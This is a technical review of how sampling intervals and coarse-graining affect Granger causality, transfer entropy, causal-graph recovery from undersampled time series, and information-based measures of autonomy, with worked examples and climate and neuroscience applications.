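Faes and colleagues compared their method with refitting on 100 simulated records of 500 points each. Refitting gave strongly biased and highly variable values, while their method followed the true curve closely. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because the data came from a short VAR, the same model the method fits in step 1. Their method also uses all 500 points at every scale, while a VAR refitted at scale 7 has only 71.

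The two state-space methods suit different data. Barnett and Seth fit the state-space model directly, so an analyst with only coarse data can use their method to get a better estimate of F in those data. The multiscale method needs fine data. Its curve is derived entirely from the fitted VAR, so it will miss any slow influence that the VAR missed.

### Carbon dioxide and temperature

Faes and colleagues applied the method to monthly global temperature and carbon dioxide from March 1958 to February 2017, 708 values of each. They removed the trends and fitted a VAR with 14 lags. For comparison, they made 100 pairs of surrogate series with the same autocorrelations and distributions as the real data but no coupling.

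At the finest scale, F was indistinguishable from the surrogate values in both directions. Above a scale of about 10, it was significant in both. They suggest that warming may raise carbon dioxide, which would amplify the effect of emissions, though they add that more robust measures need to confirm this. (The paper gives the scales as 1 to 100 years, but the record covers only 59 years, so they are probably months.)

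The surrogates are a weak test of mutual influence. They rule out unrelated series, but not a one-way influence that coarse-graining made look mutual. The results at long scales also rely on extrapolation, because a VAR with 14 monthly lags compares values at most 14 months apart. And because the analysis removed the trends, it provides little evidence about what caused the long-term warming.

The second dataset came from ice cores covering 800,000 years, resampled to one value every 730 years. F from temperature to carbon dioxide was highly significant, with peaks at around 1,000 and 10,000 years. F from carbon dioxide to temperature was significant only at very short timescales.

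### Coarse-graining can create the link

*Multiscale Analysis of Information Dynamics for Linear Multivariate Processes* (Faes, Montalto and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of the method, with plain averages instead of a low-pass filter. In one example, X drove Y with a coefficient of 0.5 after two steps, and Y had no effect on X. When X had a coefficient of 0.95 on its own past, a false influence from Y to X appeared at every scale above 2.

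The threshold is 2 because of how the blocks line up. When we average in pairs, each Y average is a noisy copy of half the previous X average, so it adds nothing to X's own record. With blocks of three, each Y average depends on one X value from the current block and two from the previous block, so it carries some information about how X changed within a block, as in the earlier averaging example. When computed using the whole recorded past, the false F is exactly zero for pairs and about 0.006 nats for threes.

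Faes and colleagues switched to a low-pass filter partly for this reason. A better filter may reduce false links, but some may remain. Their filter also has only seven weights, too few for long scales. At a scale of 10, it should remove fluctuations with a period of 10 steps, but it keeps about 73% of their amplitude. At even longer scales, it cuts the amplitude of fluctuations with a period of seven steps by little more than half at most. The long-scale climate results therefore describe lightly smoothed data with most of the values skipped, not slow variation alone.

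The one-way check suggested for economic data also works here. It consists of refitting the VAR with the coefficients for the doubtful direction set to zero, repeating steps 2 to 5, and comparing the two curves. Repeating the analysis with a longer filter shows how much the curve depends on filter length.

### Several sources at once

When two sources predict the same target, their contributions may overlap or depend on each other. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *Multiscale Information Decomposition*, split the joint transfer entropy at each scale into four parts. Two are unique, each available from one source alone. The redundant part is available from either source, and the synergistic part only from both together:

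T(X₁→Y) = unique₁ + redundant

T(X₂→Y) = unique₂ + redundant

T(X₁,X₂→Y) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

The method in the previous subsections gives the three transfer entropies on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Solving for them needs one more equation, a definition of redundancy, which Faes and colleagues take to be the smaller of the two single-source transfer entropies.

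With this choice, the transfers from individual sources may not add up to their joint transfer. For example, let Y(t) = X₁(t−1) + X₂(t−1) + noise, where the three terms are independent white noises with variance 1. Each source alone transfers 0.203 nats to Y, but together they transfer 0.549 nats.

| Definition of redundancy | Unique, each source | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of the two transfers | 0 | 0.203 | 0.347 |
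| Zero for independent sources | 0.203 | 0 | 0.144 |

Under the first definition, two unrelated sources count as wholly redundant. Faes and colleagues defend it by citing Adam Barrett's 2015 result that, for Gaussian data, most definitions proposed by then reduce to this one. The definition is therefore conventional, but readers may still expect "redundant" to mean that the sources carry the same information.

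Synergy minus redundancy equals the joint transfer entropy minus the two single-source values, whichever definition is used. This difference is 0.144 nats in both rows.

This difference can change sign with scale. In one of their simulations, a driver with a period of 10 steps affects two sources, which also have their own separate 40-step rhythms and contribute equally to the target. At short scales redundancy exceeds synergy, probably because both sources carry the driver's fast oscillation. At long scales the filter removes most of that oscillation but leaves the sources' separate slow rhythms, and synergy exceeds redundancy.

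The real data came from one epilepsy patient with eight recorded seizures. The sources were two neighbouring contacts on an electrode deep in the brain, and the targets were 64 electrodes on the cortex. Again there was net redundancy at short timescales and net synergy at long ones, although the difference was small. During seizures, redundancy and synergy both rose, so their difference barely changed.

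Unique transfer rose only from contact 12, and they suggest that this contact was closest to where the seizures began. But under their definition, only the source with the larger transfer entropy can have a unique part, equal to the difference between the two transfer entropies. The finding therefore means that contact 12's lead over contact 11 in transfer entropy grew. This difference may help locate where seizures begin, but calculating it doesn't require a four-part decomposition, and one patient is not enough to establish that it helps.

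### Scale, horizon and frequency

A longer prediction horizon or a lower frequency band can sound like a coarser scale, but each answers a different question. The horizon measures how far ahead X's past helps to predict Y, given the complete fine record. Frequency-band Granger causality measures how much of Y's variation at a given rhythm comes from X:

f(frequency) = ln [ Y's power / (Y's power − the part due to X) ]

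The average of the spectral Granger causality f over all frequencies equals the ordinary time-domain Granger causality F at the finest time step. Coarse-graining instead gives the value you would get from a smoother, more sparsely sampled record.

In the first section's example, where X is white noise, half of Y's power comes from X at every frequency, so the frequency curve is flat at 0.693 nats. Yet skip sampling cut F to 0.105 nats at a scale of 2. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from this fall that X drives only Y's fast fluctuations.

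The three also differ in whether they can create a link. If F from X to Y is zero at the finest step, f is zero at every frequency. With only two series, F is also zero at every horizon, a result Solo takes from Dufour and Renault, but coarse-graining the same pair can make F positive. With three series, a longer horizon can reveal an indirect influence. If x drives y and y drives z, the past of x helps to predict z two steps ahead but not one.

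Filtering the data to a frequency band and recomputing F is not a substitute for f, because a minimum-phase filter leaves F unchanged.

### Influence between scales

The multiscale method smooths every series to the same scale, so it can't show whether fast activity in X affects slow activity in Y. *Multiscale Granger causality analysis by à trous wavelet transform* (Stramaglia, Bassez and colleagues, 2017) separates only the source into components at different scales and leaves the target as recorded. If the transform uses only past values, it can't create a false link between two series, because the target's own record stays complete. In scalp recordings of brain activity, this approach detected a difference between two conditions, one with eyes open, that ordinary Granger causality missed.

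*Empirical Discovery of Multi-Scale Transfer of Information in Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies transfer entropy within a single series. It separates the output of a mathematical model of waves into components at different scales and measures the information passing between them. The state-space method is more limited because its results are exact only for Gaussian data. For other data, Faes and colleagues advise treating their values as measures of linear predictability, not of information.

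*Stochastic processes with multiple temporal scales* (2025) starts from the mechanism and derives how information spreads between fast and slow variables, including nonlinear ones, when their timescales are far apart. Busiello (2026), in *Resolving the backbone of multiscale interactions through mutual information rates*, builds on such results to reconstruct a tree of interactions from mutual information rates and the order of the timescales. In this theory, an influence from a slow variable to a fast one creates mutual information between them. An influence from fast to slow can only pass on existing information, so it may be real and still leave no mutual information between the two variables.

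## Recover the original causal graph from undersampled data

The multiscale method starts from fine data and works out what coarser records would show. An analyst who has only the coarse record must instead infer the influences at the native time step from the links in that record. Usually more than one causal graph fits, and the number depends on how many steps the recording skipped and what the analyst can assume about the process.

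### The rule for undersampled graphs

Draw one node for each series, and an arrow from X to Y if X directly affects Y one native step later. A series that affects its own next value has an arrow to itself, called a self-link here. If the recording keeps only every u-th step, it shows a different graph, the undersampled graph. Danks and Plis (2013), in *Learning Causal Structure from Undersampled Time Series*, give two rules for working it out:

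- An arrow runs from X to Y if the original graph has a route of exactly u steps from X to Y. The route may visit the same series more than once.
- A two-headed arrow, which stands for same-time dependence, joins X and Y if some series reaches both in the same number of steps, and that number is less than u.

The first rule uses the matrix power Aᵏ from the section on skipping, but keeps only whether each entry is zero. In the second rule, the shared source can be X itself. If X affects both its own next value and Y's, a skipped value of X drives the recorded values of both.

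Three series in a ring, each driving the next, show how badly a record can mislead.

| Steps kept | Undersampled graph |
|---|---|
| Every step | 1→2→3→1 |
| Every second | 1→3→2→1 |
| Every third | Self-links only |
| Every fourth | 1→2→3→1 |

Sampling the series at every second step reverses all the arrows in this graph. Each series affects only one other, so the result has no two-headed arrows that would show the analyst something is wrong.

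The pattern repeats forever because the ring's only loop has three steps. A loop group is a set of series that can all reach one another along arrows. Danks and Plis prove that the undersampled graph eventually stops changing only if the loop lengths in each loop group have no common factor greater than one. Any group with a self-link meets this condition because a self-link is a loop of length one.

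If series 1 in the ring also depends on its own past, every possible arrow is present by u = 4, and the graph stays the same for all slower records. The graph then shows that the three series influence one another, but not how. A group of m series with at least one self-link reaches this state by u = 2(m − 1). Most real series depend on their own past, so this loss of detail is a more common problem than reversed arrows.

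If the loop lengths meet the condition, each loop group keeps the same members at any sampling rate, and the same groups lie upstream of others. If only one member of a group has a self-link in the undersampled record, it also has one in the original graph, because a longer loop would have given a self-link to every series on it.

### Why several originals fit one record

Two series allow 16 original graphs, since each of the four possible arrows is either present or absent. Applying the rules at u = 2 shows which of them produce the same undersampled graph.

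| Links in the record | Originals that fit |
|---|---|
| None | No arrows; only 1→2; only 2→1 |
| Both self-links only | Both self-links only; 1→2 and 2→1 only |
| All possible links | All four arrows; 1→2 and 2→1 with either self-link |

The other eight originals each produce a different record, so an analyst could identify them exactly.

Knowing the sizes of the coefficients does not always shorten the list. Take this pair, in which each series depends only on the other:

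X(t) = 0.8Y(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.8X(t−1) + noise

If both noises have the same distribution, keeping every second value gives exactly the same record as two unrelated series with coefficients of 0.8 on their own pasts. In both cases, each recorded series has a coefficient of 0.64 on its own previous value, and the errors are independent.

More original graphs fit the record when the undersampling rate is unknown. If the record shows 1→2→3→1, the original ring runs the opposite way at a rate of 2 and the same way at a rate of 4, so an analyst who doesn't know the rate cannot tell which way it runs. If the record shows only three self-links, three originals fit at a rate of 3: three unconnected series, a ring in one direction, and a ring in the other. At an unknown rate, six fit, because the original could also have any two of the series driving each other while the third depends only on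 itself.

The rules assume that the native process has one lag and no same-time effects, that the recording includes every common cause, and that routes do not cancel. If these assumptions fail, the true graph may not be on the list. In the earlier pair with cancelling routes, the original has all four arrows, but its record at u = 2 has only self-links, for which the table lists two originals that are both wrong.

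The rules also apply only when samples are skipped, not when they are summed. Suppose X has no memory and drives Y, which does not depend on its own past. Summing each series in pairs produces a lagged link from X to Y, a self-link on Y and a same-time link between them. Skipping samples cannot produce this combination from any original graph of two series, so a search would find no exact fit. The closest fits all give Y a self-link that it doesn't have in the true graph.

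### Search for every original that fits

For n series there are 2^(n²) possible original causal graphs. Six series allow about 69 billion, so checking them one by one is impractical.

Plis, Danks and Yang (2015), in *Mesochronal Structure Learning*, published the first exact search for the original graph when the undersampling rate u is known. Each arrow in the undersampled graph stands for a path with u − 1 intermediate steps in the original, and the search tries different series at those steps. If a candidate graph implies an arrow that is missing from the undersampled graph, the search discards that candidate and every larger graph containing it, because adding arrows never removes a path.

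*Rate-Agnostic (Causal) Structure Learning* (Plis, Danks and colleagues, 2015) removed the need to know the undersampling rate. Its algorithms, known as RASL, undersample each candidate causal graph at successive rates, compare the results with the graph estimated from the data, and stop when the candidate's undersampled graphs start to repeat. The method is exact but slow, taking about 17 hours for one graph with six series.

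*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) proves that deciding whether any original causal graph fits the arrows found in undersampled data is NP-complete for every fixed undersampling rate of 2 or more. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in the worst case. The paper therefore encodes the two graph rules as logical constraints and solves them with Clingo, a general-purpose solver.

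They tested it at a rate of 2, on original graphs with 10% of the possible arrows. The solver handled 65 series within an hour, compared with 35 for the 2015 search, and needed only a few seconds for 35 series. They asked for at most 1,000 originals per record, so even when a case counted as solved, the solver may have returned only part of a very long list.

*A Constraint Optimization Approach to Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2017) is the journal version of a 2016 paper. *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* (Abavisani, Calhoun and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2017 paper's method as needing either a known undersampling rate or a separate run for each possible rate. That seems unfair, because the 2016 paper had already searched rates 1 to 5 together.

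GRACE-C, which Abavisani and colleagues published in 2023, adds constraints from loop groups. If the record has no link from one group to another, the solver can skip original links between them. GRACE-C took 6 seconds on the six-series graph that took RASL 17 hours, and the two methods gave identical answers on 1,000 test graphs.

Run time depends mostly on the size of the largest group of series linked by loops. With all 32 series in one group, every search at an undersampling rate of 4 ran past the 24-hour limit. But a graph of 98 series in 14 groups of seven took about 20 minutes. Clingo's memory for logical statements limited the searches to about 100 series.

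The group constraints are valid only if the loop lengths have no common factor. For example, recording a ring of four series at every second step splits it into two separate pairs. The constraints would then rule out links between the pairs, and therefore the true ring. This limitation is unlikely to matter if the series depend on their own pasts.

A fast search may still give an uninformative answer. Abavisani and colleagues suggest fMRI as an application, since the loop groups in widely used simulations of brain networks have at most seven members. They take 20 as a plausible upper limit on the rate, based on neural activity every 100 milliseconds and a scan every two seconds. However, a group of seven with at least one self-link shows every possible link by u = 12, so its internal structure can't be recovered from the graph at a rate of 20. They also note that the rate could be as low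 as 2 if activity within a scanned region takes a full second. Whether the method can help depends on the native time step, which is unknown. The graph rules also leave out the slow blood response. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (2025) continues this work for brain imaging.

The same problem affects any continuous-time process. Hyttinen and colleagues argue that a discrete process with very short steps can approximate a continuous one as closely as desired. But shortening the native step increases u, and a loop group with a self-link then shows every possible link. The graph search works best for processes with a real native step only a few times shorter than the sampling interval.

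### When the recorded graph contains errors

The search so far has started from an undersampled graph without errors, but in practice the analyst has to estimate that graph from data. A standard test for an arrow from X to Y checks whether X's previous value is related to Y's present value, given the previous values of all the other series. The test for a two-headed arrow checks whether the present values of X and Y are related, given the previous values of all the series. *Learning Dynamic Structure from Undersampled Data* (Cook, Danks and Plis) shows that undersampling makes this first step harder, even for simple processes.

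A single error in the graph estimated from undersampled data can mean that no original causal graph matches it exactly. Hyttinen and colleagues therefore also search for the closest match. Their solver adds a penalty for each link on which the estimated graph differs from the graph a candidate would produce when undersampled, and minimizes the total. The penalty can be the same for every link, or larger for links with stronger evidence in the data.

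They tested this on 100 simulated datasets, each with six series and 200 recorded values at a rate of 2. Both kinds of penalty gave good accuracy at suitable settings, with some outliers, but weighting by reliability found more of the true links for a given rate of false ones. It also took seconds for seven series, while equal penalties took tens of minutes. Larger samples shortened the search because test results conflicted less often. But even with 1,000 recorded values, the search for the best fit could handle only 12 series, compared with 65 when given a perfect graph.

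Abavisani and colleagues tested robustness by removing or adding one link at random. Their method often recovered the true original graph, except at high undersampling rates. The error was lower when they took the best-fitting graph, listed every original graph that produces the same undersampled graph, and scored only the one closest to the truth. An analyst would need outside knowledge to pick that graph.

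Testing with one wrong link is also mild, because a graph with 98 series requires 14,357 decisions about whether a link is present. An error rate of 1% would produce more than 140 mistakes. The 20-minute run time therefore doesn't mean that the method can recover a 98-series graph from real data.

### Use the coefficients and the shape of the noise

If the process is linear, the analyst can try to recover the matrix A. As with a single series, skipping samples can leave the sign ambiguous. At u = 2 with Gaussian noise, A and −A give statistically identical records, so the analyst cannot tell whether X raises or lowers Y. The review *Causal discovery and inference* describes this as a general limit on methods that use only variances and covariances.

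Skewed noise can remove the ambiguity. Take a single series with coefficient a and noise of variance 1 that has occasional large positive shocks (an exponential distribution shifted to have a mean of zero). The recorded error at u = 2 is

e(t) + a·e(t−1)

Its variance is 1.64 whether a is 0.8 or −0.8. But a large skipped shock raises the recorded value when a is 0.8 and lowers it when a is −0.8, so the skewness is 1.44 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

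Gong and colleagues' 2015 paper on subsampling extends this idea to several series. For a first-order linear process whose noises are independent, non-Gaussian and differently distributed, the record determines A except possibly for some signs. If the noises are also skewed, it determines the signs too. If the noises had the same distribution, the pair in which each series depends only on the other would still be indistinguishable from two unrelated series. Abavisani and colleagues point out that Gong and colleagues demonstrated their method on only two series.

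The shape of the noise can give only weak evidence. In the pair with cancelling routes, the recorded errors are uncorrelated but share shocks from the skipped time steps. If the noises follow a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the correlation between the squared errors is only 0.033. A test based on the squares would need about 3,500 recorded values for a 50% chance of detecting it.

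In 2017, Gong and colleagues similarly concluded that a linear process with independent non-Gaussian noises is identifiable from sums or means under some technical conditions. Recovery works best when the sums or means cover short blocks. With long blocks, it requires finding the direction of same-time links when the noise is nearly Gaussian, and Fan and colleagues found accuracy no better than guessing in that setting.

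### Record one series more often

Recovery is much easier if at least one series has no gaps. Suppose X is recorded at every step and Y only at even steps, with independent noises:

X(t) = aX(t−1) + bY(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = cX(t−1) + dY(t−1) + noise

When t is odd, the record contains X(t) and both of its causes, so an ordinary regression gives a and b. When t is even, Y(t−1) is missing, but substituting its own equation gives

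Y(t) = cX(t−1) + cdX(t−2) + d²Y(t−2) + noise

The first coefficient is c, and dividing the second by the first gives d. If c is zero, this regression gives only d², but same-time dependence still determines the sign of d when b is not zero.

Reiter (2026), in *P-Stationary Structural Equation Modeling*, describes a general version of this result. If at least one series is recorded at the native step and there are no same-time effects, variances and covariances are enough to recover almost every VAR with a finite number of lags, even when the noise is Gaussian. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2019) allow same-time effects in series recorded at different rates, but they rely on non-Gaussian noise and their model has only one lag.

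Different sampling rates can reduce accuracy even when a method accepts them. *Entropy-Based Discovery of Summary Causal Graphs in Time Series* tested one such method, whose accuracy barely changed when two series drove a third but fell significantly when one series drove two others.

Reiter's own method estimates the size of a particular effect when the graph is already known. In a simple case, s drives v, and v drives w:

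v(t) = 0.8s(t−1) + noise

w(t) = 0.5v(t−1) + noise

Suppose white noise s affects v one step later, and v affects w one step after that. If s is recorded at every step but v and w only at even steps, the value of v that drives each recorded w is always missing. The coefficient of v's effect on w can still be recovered using s. Regressing v(t) on s(t−1) gives 0.8 and regressing w(t) on s(t−2) gives 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This fails if s also affects w by another route or if s and w share an unrecorded cause. Reiter extends the approach to coefficients that vary in a regular cycle, such as the seasons, and to some cases in which every series is incomplete.

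### Use later values as proxies

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, treat the skipped values as hidden variables and use a later recorded value of the same series as a proxy for each one. If x influences z through y at a skipped step, the next recorded value of y contains some information about the skipped one. Liu and colleagues say their method can identify the entire causal structure without assuming that effects are linear or take any other particular form.

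That claim requires each series to depend on its own past. In the earlier chain of three series, none did, so a later value of y contained no information about the skipped one. The claim also fails for the pair in which each series depends only on the other, since its record can be identical to that of two unrelated series. Even when each series depends on its own past, a later value becomes a weaker proxy for the skipped one as the gap grows. With a coefficient of 0.8, a value has a correlation of 0.8 with the next value but only 0.11 with the value ten steps later.

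### Make a second recording at another rate

A slower recording can provide information that a faster one lacks. In the ring, the three series appear unconnected if we keep every third step, but the ring is visible if we keep every fourth.

*Causal Learning through Deliberate Undersampling* (Solovyeva, Danks and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses two recordings made at different sampling rates. The analyst estimates a graph from each recording, and a solver finds the original graphs that fit both. In one example, 11 original graphs fit the graph estimated at an undersampling rate of 4, but only three of them also fit the one estimated at a rate of 5. The two recordings can be made at different times, so the method is practical for equipment already running at its top speed.

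The two undersampling rates must have no common factor. Keeping every second value of a record with a rate of 4 adds no information, because the graph at a rate of 8 can be derived from the graph at a rate of 4. Getting data at a rate of 5 requires a new recording.

Solovyeva and colleagues report that adding a second sampling rate often shortens the list of possible original graphs in simulated groups of loops whose lengths have no common factor. They computed the undersampled graphs from known originals. With real data, the second graph would have its own estimation errors, and the system would have to behave the same way during both recordings.

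### Irregular gaps

A record with random gaps can be more informative than a regular one with the same number of values. Suppose a process runs for 1,000 steps and the record keeps about half of them. If it keeps every second step, no two recorded values are one step apart. If it instead keeps each step with a probability of one half, about 250 pairs of recorded values are one step apart, and those pairs show directly how one step affects the next.

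*ITSY* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear first-order model that also allows same-time effects. If the matrix P predicts the next native step, Pⁱ predicts i steps ahead, so short and long gaps provide information about the same coefficients. The method fills in missing values with these predictions while it estimates the graph.

DYNOTEARS, an existing method, illustrates the problem when missing steps are replaced with zeros. It recovered the graph perfectly when one step was missing. As more steps went missing, it lost a real link and then added a false link between variables at the same time step. It did worst when every odd step was missing, which amounts to skip sampling. ITSY recovered graphs more accurately than its competitors in simulations and on partly simulated fMRI data, but less than half of the data was missing in these tests, so they do not show how well ITSY works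 with regular skipping.

*Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTimeCausal, a method that allows nonlinear effects. It places the observations on a fine time grid, fills the gaps using its current estimate of the graph, then re-estimates the graph and repeats. This avoids some errors of simpler approaches. A monthly grid, for example, makes one variable recorded on 10 January and another recorded on 20 January look simultaneous.

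Li and colleagues prove that ReTimeCausal finds the true graph given unlimited data, assuming a finite number of lags, no same-time effects, no unrecorded common causes, and gaps that do not depend on the missing values. Regularly skipping time steps can satisfy all these assumptions and still make different original graphs indistinguishable, so the guarantee must also depend on some observations being close enough together. On the real-world benchmark CausalRivers, ReTimeCausal had an F1 score of 0.463, compared with 0.414 for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. A perfect score is 1, so ReTimeCausal still made many errors.

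Good performance with missing data is not evidence that a method can handle skip sampling. Yi and colleagues, for example, removed 10% to 50% of the values in their benchmark at random, independently for each series, which left many neighbouring values in place.

### Choose a method when the rate is known, bounded or unknown

The analyst has the most options when the rate is known. If one series is available at the native step, regression on the mixed record is the best first method, because it doesn't require a special noise distribution. If all the series have the same gaps, a graph search at the known rate is reasonable for a rate of 2 to 4 and loop groups of up to about ten series. With only a few series, a long record and clearly non-Gaussian noise, the analyst can also try to recover the coefficients. Once the rate u reaches 2(m − 1) for a group of m series with a self-link, the graph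 search can't recover the group's internal structure, so the analyst needs coefficient-based methods or finer data.

If the rate has only upper and lower bounds, the search should cover the whole range. An arrow that appears in every original graph on the list is as reliable as the assumptions and the estimated graph. An arrow that appears in only some of them is undetermined, even if it is in the first graph the solver returns. Narrower bounds can resolve such arrows. For example, if the record shows 1→2→3→1, bounds of 1 and 4 leave the ring's direction undetermined. Bounds of 3 and 4 determine it, because a rate of 3 would have left only self-links, so the rate must be 4.

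When the undersampling rate is unknown, the analyst can usually recover which series belong to the same loop group (series that all influence one another, directly or indirectly) and which groups are upstream of others, provided that each group contains a series that depends on its own past. For small graphs, the analyst can still search over all rates, because the undersampled graph eventually stops changing as the rate increases. For six series in one such group, no rate above 10 gives a new graph. A second recording at a different interval is likely to help more than a longer recording at the same interval, which reduces estimation errors but cannot distinguish original graphs that produce the same undersampled graph.

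## Test whether an autonomy or boundary verdict survives a change of timescale

A boundary verdict is a claim, based on measured information flow, about which variables form one system or how independent that system is of its surroundings. Biologists make such claims about ant colonies and microbial mats, and artificial-life researchers make them about simulated creatures. Albantakis (2021) notes in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that researchers have not agreed on a rigorous, quantifiable definition of autonomy. Several proposed measures depend on how well a system's past predicts its future, so they also depend on the time step.

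### The measures and their time step

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, calls a system autonomous if its own past improves the prediction of its future beyond what a set of external variables allows. His measure, G-autonomy, is Granger causality with the roles swapped. For a system S and an environment E,

G = ln [ error variance of S predicted from E's past / error variance of S predicted from both pasts ]

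In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Seth applied a measure of autonomy to simulated predators and prey and found that evolution increased autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) gave reasons to reformulate the measure in their work on multivariate Granger causality.

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed two information-theoretic measures in *Autonomy* (2008). With I for mutual information and the bar meaning "given", they are

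A = I( S(n+1) ; S(n) | E(n), …, E(n−m) )

A* = I( S(n+1) ; S(n) )

A suits a system that cannot influence its environment, and A* suits one that fully controls its environment. If influence runs both ways, we can't tell from the data whether the system or the environment caused a given correlation. For Gaussian variables with equal histories, A is half of G.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. They use A, with one past value of the environment, for "colonial" individuality and A* for "organismal" individuality. A third quantity measures how far the environment determines the system:

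nC = I( S(n+1) ; E(n) | S(n) )

This is the transfer entropy from E to S with one past value of each. If it is zero, the system is informationally closed.

In all these formulas, n+1 means the next recorded value, whether that comes a millisecond or a year later. (When Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, refer to a "time step approaching infinity", they mean a process that has run for a long time, not a longer sampling interval.)

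A longer sampling interval can change the verdict on even a two-state system. Let E be a fresh coin toss at every step, and let S switch state whenever the toss is heads. Then A and nC are both 0.693 nats and A* is zero, because predicting S requires knowing both S and E. If the recording keeps only every second value, one of the two tosses is missing and all three measures are zero, so what looked like a colonial individual can't be distinguished from random noise.

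### An isolated system loses autonomy on a coarse record

Take a single series with coefficient 0.9 on its own previous value and no outside influence. The environment predicts nothing, so the first error variance is the whole variance of the series. Over k steps, the latest recorded value explains a share of 0.9^(2k), which gives

G = −ln( 1 − 0.9^(2k) )

G is 1.66 nats when every step is recorded, 0.43 when every fifth step is recorded and 0.13 when every tenth is, though the system itself doesn't change. If the record contains averages over blocks of ten steps instead of every tenth value, G is 0.34 nats.

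In a continuous version of this process, G grows without limit as the sampling interval shrinks, and each halving of an already short interval adds about 0.69 nats. Granger causality from the environment shrinks towards zero, as it did in the model with a 30-millisecond delay. With fast enough sampling, a process of this kind will therefore always seem to depend more on its own past than on its surroundings.

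G here depends only on the sampling interval relative to how quickly the system's memory decays. A system whose memory decays ten times as fast has a G of 0.13 nats when sampled at every step. The research summary *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) likewise reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. A difference in G between two systems may therefore mean only that one changes more slowly. For instance, raising the coefficient from 0.9 to 0.95 increases G from 1.66 to 2.33 nats. When G rises during evolution, an analyst should check whether the creatures' behaviour also became more persistent.

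### When the environment overtakes the system

An isolated system at least stays closed at every interval. Now let a slowly changing environment drive the system:

S(t) = 0.8·S(t−1) + 0.2·E(t−1) + noise of variance 0.36

E(t) = 0.98·E(t−1) + noise of variance 0.0396

The second noise variance gives E a variance of 1. The table shows the three measures in nats, using one past value of each series, as Krakauer and colleagues do.

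| Steps between values | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.540 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.254 | 0.060 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.006 | 0.138 |
| 50 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.026 |

If "autonomous" means that the system's past contributes more than the environment's (A greater than nC), S is autonomous only at intervals of up to three steps. The effect of S's own state fades within a few steps, while E persists for dozens and keeps pushing S in the same direction.

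Using A* instead of A extends the range to nine steps. But at long intervals, A* is high mostly because the current value of S indicates the state of E, which then determines S's future. Krakauer and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of two coupled units. Strong coupling to the environment appeared as environmental determination when the environment was random, but as high A* with low nC when the environment had memory.

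The boundary of an individual also depends on the sampling interval. To find that boundary, Krakauer and colleagues suggest adding variables to the system and checking whether its individuality increases. But they show that A and A* can never fall as the system grows, so they propose a penalty for size. Suppose the penalty is 1 nat per variable. When the data are sampled at every step, adding E to S raises A* by 1.36 nats, so the boundary includes both. When they are sampled at every tenth step, the gain is only 0.46 nats, so the boundary excludes E.

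### A test protocol

The following procedure shows how far a verdict depends on the time step.

1. State the verdict as an inequality, such as A > nC. A study of simulated or real ecosystems might follow *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which counts a group of species as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. A claim of closure needs a threshold, such as nC below 0.01 nats, since estimates from real data are rarely exactly zero.
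2. Recompute both sides over a range of intervals, keeping the span of the history fixed, so that a longer or shorter history cannot cause a change in the verdict.
3. Simulate a model in which the verdict is true and another in which it is false. Record both exactly as the real data were recorded, with the same skipping or averaging, noise and number of observations. If the two models give similar results at some interval, the data cannot settle the question there.
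4. Report the range of intervals over which the inequality holds, with its uncertainty, and list the intervals at which the test could not decide.

Step 2 matters for the table because its one-value history spans a different length of time in each row. When both predictors use the complete fine-grained past, the verdict still switches, at five steps instead of four, so the switch is not an artefact of short histories.

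The choice of intervals needs care. In the earlier two-way loop, X affects Y after one step and Y affects X after three. The net flow from X to Y, F(X→Y) − F(Y→X), varies with the interval as follows.

| Steps between values | Net flow from X to Y, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.02 |

Testing consecutive intervals shows that the inferred direction alternates. An analyst who tried only intervals of one, five and nine steps would find the same direction every time and call the result robust.

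### Time-reversal testing

Some analysts guard against false directions by repeating the analysis on time-reversed data. In *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015) compare the net flow in the original and reversed series. If the net flow from X to Y is lower in the reversed series, they infer that X drives Y. A stricter version requires the net flow to change sign.

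The method was designed for noisy, mixed signals. Two scalp electrodes may pick up the same set of mutually unrelated brain signals in different proportions, which can produce Granger causality between the electrodes. But the correlations between such mixtures are the same forward and backward in time, so reversing the recordings leaves the net flow unchanged and the test correctly finds no influence.

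Winkler and colleagues also prove that the test finds the right direction for a one-way VAR whose errors are uncorrelated within a time step. In reversed time, the target's values help predict the source because the source influenced them, so the source's error variance falls. Reversal does not change the determinant of the error covariance matrix, so the target's error variance must rise.

They tested coarse recording on simulated pairs of series with one-way influence, five lags and random coefficients, repeating each experiment 300 times. Neither the time-reversal test nor the net flow alone produced spurious causality, whether they skipped values or averaged them. Ordinary Granger causality was less robust. This is encouraging, but they kept 2,000 recorded values at every interval, while an analyst thinning an existing record would have fewer values as the interval grew.

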